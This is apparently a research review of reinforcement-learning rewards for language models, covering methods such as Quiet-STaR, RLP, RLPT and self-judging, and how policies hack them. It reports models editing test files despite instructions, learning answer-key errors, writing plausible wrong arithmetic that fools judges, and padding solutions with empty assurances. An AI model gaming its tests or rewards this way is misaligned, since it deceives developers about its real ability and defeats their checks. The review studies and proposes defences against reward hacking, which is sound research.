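Leakage lets a policy beat the ceiling without changing the target, but sometimes the policy can change the target itself. Zhong's team gave models access to the test files. On one set of contradictory tasks, Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, despite instructions not to. Making the files read-only stopped the editing but not other tricks, such as writing code that recognises a particular test. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

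A less obvious way for a forecaster to influence its score is to affect which of its forecasts gets tested. Boeken and colleagues consider a forecaster who predicts the number of Covid cases both with and without social distancing. Policymakers read the forecasts and choose one option, and the forecaster's score depends on what happens next. Even if the forecasts don't affect the number of cases under either option, they can affect which option the policymakers choose. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail to ensure correct forecasts in this situation.

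A policy that predicts documents would have a similar opportunity if it could choose which passages count towards its reward. It could pick ones that are easy to predict, such as the word after "once upon a", and earn nearly the maximum reward without altering any documents. The developer therefore has to control the choice of passages as well as their content.

### Targets that are fixed but wrong

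A policy learns the errors in human writing just as it learns the misprints in an answer key. Suppose 40 per cent of the Marys in these documents are doctors, but only 30 per cent of the documents say so. The policy still gets the highest average log score by stating 30 per cent. Human writing is also incomplete. A published proof rarely includes the failed attempts, so a policy that predicts proofs gets no reward for knowing which approaches fail.

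Wrong targets also make the highest rewards misleading. If 5 per cent of the answers in an answer key are misprinted, a policy that solves every problem correctly earns 0.95. A policy can earn more only by learning the misprints, so any policy that scores above 0.95 is worse than the one that gets everything right.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the answer labels for up to 90 per cent of the training problems. For Llama on mathematics and Qwen on graph problems, performance on new problems fell once at least half of the labels were wrong. Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them. A developer watching only the reward would have had little reason to suspect the labels. The errors did less harm to Qwen models whose earlier training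 had included a lot of relevant material.

An external target's error rate doesn't change during training, so a developer can check a sample of the answer key once to estimate how much of the reward comes from mistakes. With a majority vote, the developer would have to keep checking.

The known error rate also suggests when to stop training. If 5 per cent of the answers are misprinted, a training reward well above 0.95 is a sign that the policy has begun to learn the misprints. Badger and Neligeorge similarly found that, in ordinary next-token training, models trained to approach the estimated entropy of each token, but not to go below it, generalised better than models trained without regard to entropy.

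## Predicting held-out text as a reinforcement-learning reward

Since 2024, several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train language models to predict human-written text that the policy can't see while it writes. All of these methods use an external target, but they differ in how they measure whether a prediction fits the text, and some use the policy's own weights in the measurement.

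### Ordinary training as a reward

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary next-token training is equivalent to a simple form of reinforcement learning. The policy guesses one token. If the guess matches the document, the reward is 1/p, where p is the probability the policy gave to that token; otherwise it is 0. Training treats the reward as a constant, so the policy gains nothing by lowering p to increase the reward for correct guesses.

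In the example about Mary, a policy that guesses each word at its true frequency earns 2 for a correct *nurse* and 5 for a correct *therapist*. It guesses *therapist* less often, but the larger reward makes up for this exactly. Training therefore reinforces the three words in proportion to how often they occur (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), and the policy does not change. If every correct guess earned 1 instead, the proportions would be 0.5², 0.3² and 0.2², or 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and the policy would drift towards always answering *nurse*.

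Wu and colleagues also varied this reward while training models with up to 20 billion parameters. A somewhat larger reward for correct tokens concentrated the models' probabilities on fewer tokens but hardly changed their perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it falls as predictions improve. These models did better than the standard models in later reinforcement learning on mathematics.

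In the newer methods, the model writes a chain of thought before making its prediction. A document doesn't include the reasoning needed to predict each next word, so ordinary training has no reasoning to imitate. Reinforcement learning can still train the chain of thought because it requires only a way to score the thoughts.

### Quiet-STaR and the next chapter of a novel

Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, trained Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, to write short thoughts after every token of a web page. The model writes several thoughts at each position, and the reward for each one is

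r = log P(next few tokens | text so far, thought) − log P̄(next few tokens | text so far)

where P̄ is the average of that probability over all the thoughts at the position. P blends the model's predictions with and without the thought, and a small added network chooses the proportions. A perfect predictor would gain nothing from such thoughts, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, but real models often predict better if they can work in steps.

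After training on web pages about mathematics, the model improved on two tests it had not trained on. Its accuracy rose from 5.9 to 10.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 36.3 to 47.2 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1 and 42.6 per cent. The model got better mainly at predicting difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem that applies, and hardly improved on most tokens. In several runs the test scores eventually fell.

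The next few tokens are an external target, but the policy scores its own thoughts, so training changes the scorer as well as the thoughts. Dong and colleagues complained that policies trained on this reward learn to repeat the target token in their thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues themselves found that some of the most useful thoughts were close to continuations of the text. In one example, a thought suggested that part of a proof was "the more difficult", and the text then described that part as the "trickiest for students". The policy couldn't see the next words, so the thought was a real and fairly good prediction. But it contains very little reasoning, which might reasonably disappoint a developer who wanted the reward to teach reasoning.

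A year later, Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, applied a similar reward to novels. Their policy reads a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasons and writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a frozen copy of the starting model to predict the chapter that the novelist wrote:

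I = [1 − PPL(chapter | story, plan) / PPL(chapter | story)] × 100

PPL stands for perplexity. If the plan lowers it from 20.0 to 19.7, the improvement I is 1.5 per cent. The reward is 0 for improvements below 0.05 per cent, 0.5 for those from 0.05 to 1 per cent, 0.9 for those from 1 to 2 per cent, and 1 for anything larger. Gurung and Lapata call the method VR-CLI, short for Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement. The chapter and the copy of the model that scores it stay fixed during training, so the policy has less influence over this reward than over Quiet-STaR's.

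The data came from 30 books, 22 of them for training. All were published in or after 2024, which reduced the chance that the models had already been trained on them. People who work in creative writing compared chapters that the frozen model wrote with and without the plans. For the 7-billion-parameter model, chapters based on the trained model's plans had an estimated 76.5 per cent probability of being preferred to chapters written without a plan, and 64.7 per cent to chapters based on an untrained model's plans. Each comparison used only 20 judgements. Across 60 judgements, the correlation between the improvement in perplexity and people's preferences was 0.33, so the fact that a plan makes the real chapter more likely is only a weak sign that it will lead to a better story.

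### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Dong and colleagues' Reinforcement Pre-Training, from June 2025, doesn't use the policy's probabilities in its main reward. The policy reads the beginning of a text, reasons, and commits itself to a prediction of what comes next. A simple program then compares the prediction with the document byte by byte, a byte being roughly one character of English text:

- r = 1 if the prediction is identical to the first l bytes of the true continuation, and a token of that continuation ends at byte l
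- r = 0 otherwise

Here l is the length of the prediction. Suppose the document continues with "nurse in the children's ward", and each word is one token. The predictions "nurse" and "nurse in" each earn a reward of 1, but "nur" earns 0 because it stops inside a token, and "doctor" earns 0 because it is wrong. Comparing bytes lets the policy predict several tokens at once, but a long correct prediction earns no more than a short one, so the policy has an incentive to keep predictions short.

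The target and the comparator are both out of the policy's reach, and there is no scorer.

Dong and colleagues trained on OmniMATH, which contains 4,428 competition problems with solutions from public websites. Many tokens in such texts are easy to predict from the context, so the researchers first filtered them using a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. They calculated the entropy of that model's 16 most likely next tokens at each position and dropped the positions where it was low. This filter matters particularly for GRPO, because the model being trained learns nothing from an easy token if all its attempts succeed.

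The policy was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length. It made eight attempts at each prediction, and the main run lasted 1,000 steps with no KL penalty. On 200 held-out OmniMATH samples, the share of correct next-token predictions was as follows, in per cent:

| | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
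| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

"Hard" tokens are those at which the starting model's entropy was above 1.5. At first, reasoning made the predictions far worse, so much of the training must have gone into learning to use reasoning for this unusual task at all. By the end, reasoning had an advantage of three to four percentage points over direct prediction, enough to match a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

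Part of the gain may come from familiarity with competition solutions rather than from reasoning, because the policy had trained on OmniMATH and the directly predicting model had not. The natural control would be a model given ordinary next-token training on the same texts. Dong and colleagues trained such a model, but they report its accuracy at answering questions, which fell from 51.2 to 10.7 per cent, and not its accuracy at predicting tokens.

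On those questions, Reinforcement Pre-Training raised accuracy to 56.3 per cent. A further round of reinforcement learning with known answers raised it to 58.3 per cent, while the starting model reached 52.7 per cent after the same round. Part of that difference could be chance, because there were only 200 test questions. The trained model also gained 2.9 points on SuperGPQA and 2.2 on MMLU-Pro, two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

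The token accuracies tell us more about hacking than these scores do. The reward and the test use almost the same measure on different texts, so a policy can't score well on new texts merely by learning a judge's quirk. It has to predict the tokens or already know them, and the model may have memorised solutions from public websites.

One of the alternative rewards in the paper's appendix would be much easier to exploit. A correct token still earned 1, but a wrong token earned the probability that the policy gave it. A policy that always predicted *banana* with near certainty would earn almost the full reward on every document. Dong and colleagues found that the alternative rewards generally performed about as well as the exact comparison, so the loophole evidently did no serious harm in their runs. A correct token still earned at least as much as a wrong one, which may have kept the policy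 learning to predict the right tokens. They don't report whether the policy became more confident in its wrong answers.

Another drawback of a literal comparison is that in the example traces, the policy spends some of its reasoning on whether the next token starts with a space or is a backslash from the formatting code. These details matter if the reward depends on exact bytes, but they have little to do with mathematics.

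### RLP

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, October 2025) rewards a thought according to how much it helps the policy predict the next token. The work came mainly from NVIDIA.

1. Pick a position in a document at random.
2. Let the policy write a group of thoughts about what comes next. Most runs used 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each.
3. Show the policy the text and one of the thoughts, and record the probability p that it gives to the true next token.
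4. Show the text without the thought to a slowly updated copy of the policy, and record its probability p̄ for the same token.
5. Use the difference between the logarithms as the reward: r = log p − log p̄.

Suppose the copy gives *nurse* a probability of 0.5 and *therapist* 0.2, and after a thought the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.1. The reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, if the document continues with *nurse*, and ln(0.1/0.2), or about −0.69, if it continues with *therapist*. Every thought therefore gets a graded reward, even when the policy's most likely word is wrong.

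Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that, on average, this reward equals the reduction in the loss on the next token. Maximising it therefore means looking for thoughts that improve the prediction. Training directly adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the thoughts. However, the same network writes the thoughts and makes the predictions, so any update can change both. The scorer is therefore part of the model being trained, even though the next token comes from external text.

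After every step, the copy's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the policy's current weights. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that a frozen copy would fall too far behind the policy to be a useful comparison, while a copy with no lag would push the difference between the two scores towards zero and "invite degenerate strategies". They describe the lag as a deliberate protection against reward hacking.

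It's hard to see how the lag could have that effect in the algorithm as published. The copy gives a token the same score regardless of the thought, so that score cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The algorithm therefore compares each thought only with the others in its group, much as Quiet-STaR does.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues first tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model that had not yet learned to reason at length. They then applied it to an unfinished version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, which had seen 19.8 trillion tokens. It received only 250 million tokens of RLP, and the comparison model went on to 20 trillion tokens of ordinary training. The average scores on tests of mathematics and science, in per cent, were:

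| | Before post-training | After identical post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, starting model | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary training | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, ordinary training | 42.8 | 65.3 |
| Nemotron 12B, RLP | 61.3 | 68.1 |

Post-training here consisted of imitating worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with known answers. It reduced the Nemotron model's lead from 18.5 points to 2.8. Much of the early lead probably came from the habit of reasoning before answering, which the ordinary model also learned during post-training. Results on individual tests were mixed. Before post-training, RLP had lowered the score on the AMC 2023 mathematics competition from 70.6 to 57.2 per cent. Afterwards, the ordinary model was still ahead on the science tests when the researchers averaged four sampled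 answers per question.

The experiments on the smaller model provide better evidence that the reward itself helps, because their comparisons were more thorough. Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared RLP on 170 million tokens with ordinary training on 6 billion tokens from the same dataset, which takes about as much computation. RLP averaged 43.4 per cent and ordinary training 38.0. RLP on academic papers, textbooks and web pages also raised the average, from 34.2 per cent for the starting model to between 41.6 and 42.1. However, the thoughts had to be long enough, and with a limit of 64 tokens the average fell to 11.5 per cent, far below the starting model's.

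In a comparison on the small Qwen model, RLP beat Reinforcement Pre-Training 43.4 to 41.7 per cent when both trained on the same number of input tokens, and 42.9 to 35.7 per cent when both used the same amount of computation. Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute this to RLP's graded reward, which provides information about every thought. An exact-match reward gives eight wrong guesses the same score.

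Such groups are probably common for a model that starts out poor at the task. Dong and colleagues started from a model that could already reason, which they list as a limitation, so the gap might be smaller for stronger models. RLP gets its richer feedback by using the policy's own probabilities to measure the fit, so one more part of the reward depends on the policy.

### RLPT

Predicting one token at a time rewards many details unrelated to meaning. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the policy predict whole segments of text, which are sentences by default. The method, RLPT, is easy to confuse with RLP, which appeared shortly after the Chinese company Tencent published RLPT in September 2025.

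RLPT alternates between two tasks. In one, the policy reads a text up to a certain point and predicts the next sentence. In the other, it reads the text before and after a gap and fills in what is missing. In both cases the policy reasons first and then marks its final prediction. A separate language model, which serves as the comparator, reads the prediction and the true text and returns a score:

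- r = 1 if the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the true continuation
- r = 0 otherwise

The objective is the average reward on the first task plus λ times the average reward on the second, where λ is between 0 and 1. For a document that continues "Mary is a nurse. She works nights", the prediction "Mary works as a nurse" should get a reward of 1, although a byte-by-byte comparison would give it 0.

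At first, the comparator accepted a prediction only if it had exactly the same meaning as the next sentence, which turned out to be too strict. Some sentences in a mathematical text contain a single formula, and others solve an entire part of the problem, so the policy often predicted several sentences' worth of content at once. The comparator rejected these predictions even if everything in them was right. Li and colleagues call these errors false positives, but their description fits false negatives, since good predictions earned no reward.

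They therefore gave the comparator several sentences of the true text and told it to accept any prediction that matched the beginning in meaning. With this prefix reward, training was more stable, and the policy wrote longer responses and did better on mathematics problems. The change also shows that a low reward can come from a comparator checking for the wrong thing, even when the target is external and correct.

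Li and colleagues used text from sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and online discussions, and added high-quality questions and answers for the mathematics experiments. They trained three base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model on examples of following instructions, because a base model can't reliably carry out the prediction task without this step.

RLPT then raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 59.7 to 64.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3 to 39.4 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 20.6 to 27.2 per cent on the 2024 edition and from 21.9 to 27.2 per cent on the 2025 edition. Further reinforcement learning with known answers raised the AIME scores to 29.9 and 29.0 per cent, compared with 27.6 and 27.7 per cent for the same training without RLPT.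 Most gains were smaller for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The improvements are sizeable, but the results compare RLPT only with the same model before it trained on the additional text, not with a model given ordinary next-token training on that text. It's therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the data, especially in mathematics, where the data included curated questions and answers.

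The true text is also external here, and the comparator is separate from the policy. But the comparator is a language model that has to interpret the policy's sentence, so it is easier to mislead than a byte comparison. For example, it might score a vague prediction as having the same meaning as a precise one. Li and colleagues accepted this risk to get a reward that doesn't depend on wording.

### Later variants

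Most of the later methods keep an external text and change how they measure the fit. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes a reward for continuations of k tokens. A model turns both the policy's continuation and the true one into hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally for each token. The reward is their average similarity, position by position:

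R = (1/k) × [φ(h₁, h₁*) + ... + φ(h_k, h_k*)]

Here h denotes the hidden states of the prediction, h* those of the true text, and φ the similarity measure. A prediction that is close to the true text but not identical can earn partial credit without a judge. The true text stays fixed, but if the policy's own network computes the hidden states, training can change how the network represents that text.

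*OPERA* (2026) includes two explicit protections against hacking. The method divides a chain of thought into steps and counts how many raise the probability of a reference response. It ignores the size of each rise, so that a policy can't gain extra reward from a few large fluctuations. It also reduces the reward for each additional step, because otherwise the policy could increase its reward by writing more. The method still seems to have a weakness, because it doesn't penalize steps that lower the probability. A policy could in principle introduce a mistake and then be rewarded for correcting it. The smaller reward for later steps should limit this but wouldn't rule it out.

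*LoopRPT* (2026) extends Reinforcement Pre-Training to models that refine their hidden states in several passes before predicting a token. These models don't produce their reasoning as text, so developers can't read it to check for reward hacking.

Another objection is that predicting ordinary text may be the wrong training task. According to *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), training on general web text gives a model broad knowledge of language but leaves its output poorly matched to reasoning tasks. The paper's method instead has the model write out reasoning for such tasks and rewards results that a program can verify.

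These experiments are still small compared with the training of leading models. The largest models in the experiments with Reinforcement Pre-Training, RLP and RLPT had 14 billion parameters. RLP raised the average score of one of these, Qwen3-14B-Base, from 60.7 to 65.0 per cent after a billion tokens, and it rewarded only one token per document. Dong and colleagues found that prediction accuracy rose smoothly with computation, but their run lasted only 1,200 steps. A more capable policy trained for longer would have many more opportunities to discover exploits.

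### Signs of hacking

The three main papers evaluate their methods mostly by benchmark scores, which measure hacking only indirectly. Higher scores on unrelated tests make it unlikely that the policies learned only to hack the reward, but some of the reward could still have come from hacking. None of the comparisons replaces the human text with a model-generated target while leaving the rest of the reward unchanged.

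The most direct observation comes from *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which reports that policies trained with VR-CLI, the reward for planning novels, repeated themselves a great deal in their reasoning. Some of that reasoning was writing advice that a developer could have put in the prompt. Such advice can earn reward if it shifts the frozen model's predictions toward polished fiction in general, because this raises the probability of nearly any published chapter. The policy is then rewarded without having worked out anything about the story.

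The paper's remedy is to check each plan against a random chapter from a different book:

R = I(true chapter) − γ × I(random chapter)

where γ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose γ is 1 and a plan improves the perplexity of the true chapter by 2 per cent. If it also improves the random chapter by 1.5 per cent, only 0.5 remains, while a plan that helps with the true chapter alone keeps the full 2. Training with this reward produced much more varied reasoning. Using another chapter from the same book would be a stricter test of whether a plan fits the current events, but it could also discourage the policy from mentioning true facts about characters who appear in both.

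The policy in VR-CLI could not change the target or the scorer, so neither caused the repetition. The reward measured whether the chapter became more likely but not why, and generic advice was apparently an easy way to raise that likelihood.

A policy may also find the answer elsewhere in its input. *MMRPT* (2025) describes a related method in which the policy has to use a picture to fill in a word missing from its caption. If a caption mentions a dog twice and only the second mention is missing, the policy can copy the word from the first. The method therefore hides only the first occurrence of a repeated word and shows the caption only up to the end of that sentence. It also hides one word at a time so the policy can't use one gap to work out another.

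## Targets and verdicts that come from the policy itself

Suppose a policy has to multiply 17 by 24, and it writes "340 + 58 = 398". The correct answer is 408, because 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. If the policy judges its own answers, it may accept 398 because the working looks orderly. If it trains on majority votes and 9 of its 16 attempts give 398, then 398 becomes the target. If it wrote the question and recorded 398 as the reference answer, a later attempt that gives 408 gets no reward.

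In all three cases, the policy can change the target it is scored against. It can change a judge's verdict by writing more convincingly, a majority vote by giving the same answer more often, and self-written references by writing different questions or recording different answers. Researchers accept this risk because these methods need no answer key, and some work surprisingly well.

### More convincing wrong answers

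Zhou's study of self-judging is the most detailed. In each round of self-play, a Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions from GSM8K, then scored them without seeing the correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones. A separate program compared the final answers with the correct ones, but its results were not used in training.

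On the full test set of 1,319 questions, the share of answers that the 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 per cent. By the end, the judge overstated the policy's accuracy by about 74 percentage points. Three separate runs gave nearly the same result.

Zhou also ran a control with the same data and algorithm, but rewarded matches with the true answer. The gap between the judge's pass rate and the real accuracy moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. With the judge's verdict as the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the verdicts caused the inflated pass rate. It doesn't separate the effect of the target from that of the comparator, because the control replaced both. The small gain in accuracy suggests that the external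 target mostly prevented harm here and taught the policy little.

The policy had not found a quirk of one particular judge. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter than before, with tidy working and faulty arithmetic, and other models accepted more of them too:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | After training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65 | 91 |
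| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, only if all three accept | 44 | 55 |

The last row shows that using a panel of judges did not fix the problem. A unanimous panel is much stricter than its members only if they make different mistakes, and these judges made many of the same ones. All three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent.

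Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose every judge responds to the same signal s, which is how plausible an answer looks, and judge i accepts a wrong answer with probability q_i(s), which never falls as s rises. Then

E[q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] × E[q₂(s)] × E[q₃(s)]

so the panel accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges would. A policy that learns to write more plausible errors raises all three probabilities at once. When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, went from accepting 56 per cent of them to 85 per cent.

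### How far a judge can overstate accuracy

The size of the gap depends on how many wrong answers there are for the judge to accept. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate p is then

p = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

and subtracting the accuracy gives

p − a = (1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a

The inequality holds because f is at most 1 and m is at least 0, so the bound means only that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers. If a is instead the accuracy before training, the bound is a prediction that could be false, because the gap could exceed it if training made the policy less accurate.

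In the main experiment, the ceiling was 79.1 points and the measured gap was 73.5. However, that experiment used an unusual format, with reasoning turned off and short structured answers, which Zhou chose to lower the model's accuracy without changing the task. When the same model could reason first, it started at 83.6 per cent accuracy, so the ceiling was 16.4 points, and the gap was only 8.6. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge slightly understated the policy's accuracy.

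The dramatic figures therefore come from a policy that could not reason. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54 per cent of the policy's wrong answers after training, but there were fewer of them. Developers who train on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where accuracy is low, would have less protection.

The models were also small, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and most runs lasted only two rounds. In a replication with Gemma-3-12B, three of five runs showed clear inflation and two showed none, so a policy that trains on its own verdicts doesn't always learn to exploit them.

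### Judges that answer first

Zhou nearly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers by making a small change to the judging procedure. When told to solve the question itself before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9 per cent of them. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. False acceptances fell to 1.2 per cent, although the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

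If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake independently. Suppose the policy says that 17 × 24 is 398. A judge that works out 408 will reject this however neat the working is, and one that gets 418 will reject it too. The judge has to be wrong to accept a wrong answer, so

f ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's own accuracy on those questions. Qwen3-4B solved 93 per cent of them, so f should be at most 7 per cent. The judge that accepted 71.9 per cent can't have been solving the questions independently, whatever its instructions said.

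Hiding the policy's answer while the judge worked gave about the same result. The judge accepted roughly 1 per cent of wrong answers and 97 per cent of correct ones. Zhou also used these verdicts as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and the policy's accuracy barely changed.

This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that only text from outside can prevent this kind of hacking. Nobody supplied an answer key, and the target came from a model no better than the policy. The result still fits the causal definition of an external target. If the judge solves the question without seeing the policy's answer, nothing the policy writes in that round can change the target, which is then much like one that a frozen copy wrote in advance. The target's independence from the output protects the reward, and having a human write the target is one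 way to get that independence. The policy could still influence the target through the weights if the judge shares its updates, and two rounds are too few to rule this out.

The method fails when the judge can't solve the problem. Zhou tested this without training, by generating 16 programs for each of 120 problems and selecting those that a judge preferred. When Qwen3-1.7B was the judge, its verdicts overstated the selected programs' success by 59 points, and by 64 when it committed to a solution first. For Qwen3-8B, committing first reduced the overstatement from 38 points to 23. The failure is consistent with the bound, under which a judge that solves only 40 per cent of the problems could accept up to 60 per cent of the wrong answers.

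School mathematics probably also makes the method look better than it is. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter policy got about a fifth of the questions right, so a judge that solved 93 per cent of them was evidently reasoning before it answered. In ordinary training the policy would reason too, and the questions it got wrong would tend to be ones that are also hard for an equally capable judge. Judge and policy might then share misconceptions. The comparison also needs a final answer that a program can match, which essays and advice don't have.

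### Adding a few true answers

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) got much better results from self-judging, at least at first. In their method, RLME, an evaluator is given the question, the policy's solution and the prompt "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigns to "Yes". In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was both policy and evaluator. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as in a run that rewarded correct answers.

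Low accuracy at the start leaves room for both hacking and learning. Zhou's policy started out about as inaccurate as Rentschler and Roberts's, but it didn't improve. Theirs probably did because they let it write out full solutions, so for a long time the easiest way to convince the evaluator was to get more questions right.

When Rentschler and Roberts kept training far past this point, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled up with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

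Giving the evaluator the true answers to some of the training questions did help. Accuracy stayed stable when it had answers for 10 per cent of the questions, and slipped slightly but didn't collapse when it had them for only 1 per cent.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's judgement of correctness. The form of the reward may also explain why so few were enough. Once a policy can get the evaluator to accept almost any solution, its solutions to an ordinary question all earn nearly the same reward. For example, "Yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by only 0.04 on a logarithmic scale. If the evaluator is given the true answer, a correct solution might get 0.99 and a wrong one 0.01, a difference of 4.6. RLME doesn't divide rewards by the group's standard deviation, so one such question can outweigh a hundred ordinary ones. Under standard GRPO,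 which does, 1 per cent might not be enough.

The result comes from a single small model on school mathematics. If it holds more widely, developers could train mostly on questions where the model judges its own answers, and need true answers for only a small sample.

### Where self-judging has worked

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (RLSR; Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest successes. It uses tasks whose answers are much easier to check than to find. In one, the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a total. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of Qwen 2.5 7B judged the policy's solutions and was shown only the final expression, not the reasoning around it.

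The judge's instructions were crucial. Simonds and colleagues tried four versions, and the policy learned to exploit three of them. With the fourth and most explicit version, the policy improved by about 20 per cent, as much as it did when a program checked the arithmetic instead. They needed that program to discover which instructions worked, so they relied on true verdicts to design the reward, even though the reward itself used none.

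They then applied the method to integration problems, using practice questions that the model had generated itself. The model scored 43 per cent on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, 8 per cent better than its baseline and about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In another run, GPT-4o judged a stronger policy, whose score rose from 50 to 67 per cent even though GPT-4o could solve only 42 per cent of the problems itself. A judge can check a proposed integral by differentiating it, which is far easier than finding it. A judge that instead compared answers with its own would have struggled here. The exam has only 20 problems, so each is worth five percentage points and the smaller differences mean little.

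Self-judging can also reward qualities that an answer key doesn't record. Rentschler and Roberts gave policies the correct answer with each training question, then tested them with a random wrong answer. A policy trained to match the true answer usually wrote solutions supporting whatever answer it was given. Another policy, trained with an evaluator that checked whether the solution followed logically from the question, got over 80 per cent right despite the misleading hint.

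*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Meta, 2024) is the best-known example for general instructions. Llama 2 70B generated answers, scored them and was trained on the resulting preferences for three rounds. It then beat Claude 2 and Gemini Pro on AlpacaEval 2.0. That benchmark also relies on a language model's preferences, so the result can't show whether the answers became more correct or just more appealing.

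*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to mathematics, where correctness is easier to measure. Over three rounds, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.6 to 32.7 per cent, while that of Qwen-2.5-7B fell only from 74.2 to 71.6 per cent. The smaller model's scores for its own answers were poor indicators of correctness, which probably explains its larger drop.

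### When wrong votes cancel out

Majority votes worked better as targets in Fang and colleagues' experiments. Llama scored 49.8 per cent on MATH-500 when trained on majority votes and 49.7 per cent when trained on true answers to the same problems. Qwen scored 75.4 and 74.8 per cent, respectively. However, success in a short run doesn't mean that the reward is safe.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tested the same kind of reward over longer training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered each question 32 times and trained with the most common answer as the target. On two of the three sets of training problems, it matched the peak accuracy of training on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at roughly three quarters of the level that training on true answers eventually reached, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. By then the policy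 was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

Fang and colleagues saw a similar failure on problems that their policy had written. The reasoning was often correct, but the policy then gave 0 as the final answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 11.6 per cent. They prevented this by dropping questions on which the attempts agreed too little or too much, and the same model reached 52.6 per cent. In the experiments on DAPO, training on only the easiest third of the problems had a similar effect. Both filters work without true answers, because agreement among the attempts is a fairly good sign that a question is easy.

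Surprisingly, majority votes work even when many of them are wrong. The vote on a question returns the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against looking at questions singly, because each update combines the rewards from hundreds of them. In the batches they studied, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it.

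They write the update from majority votes as

G_vote = (1 − β) G_true + E

where G_true is the update that true answers would produce, β is the part of it that the votes fail to deliver, and E is a push in an unrelated direction. If the wrong votes have nothing in common, their pushes partly cancel. With four times as many questions, the useful part of the update grows about fourfold, but the errors only double. If every wrong vote pushes the same way, a larger batch doesn't help.

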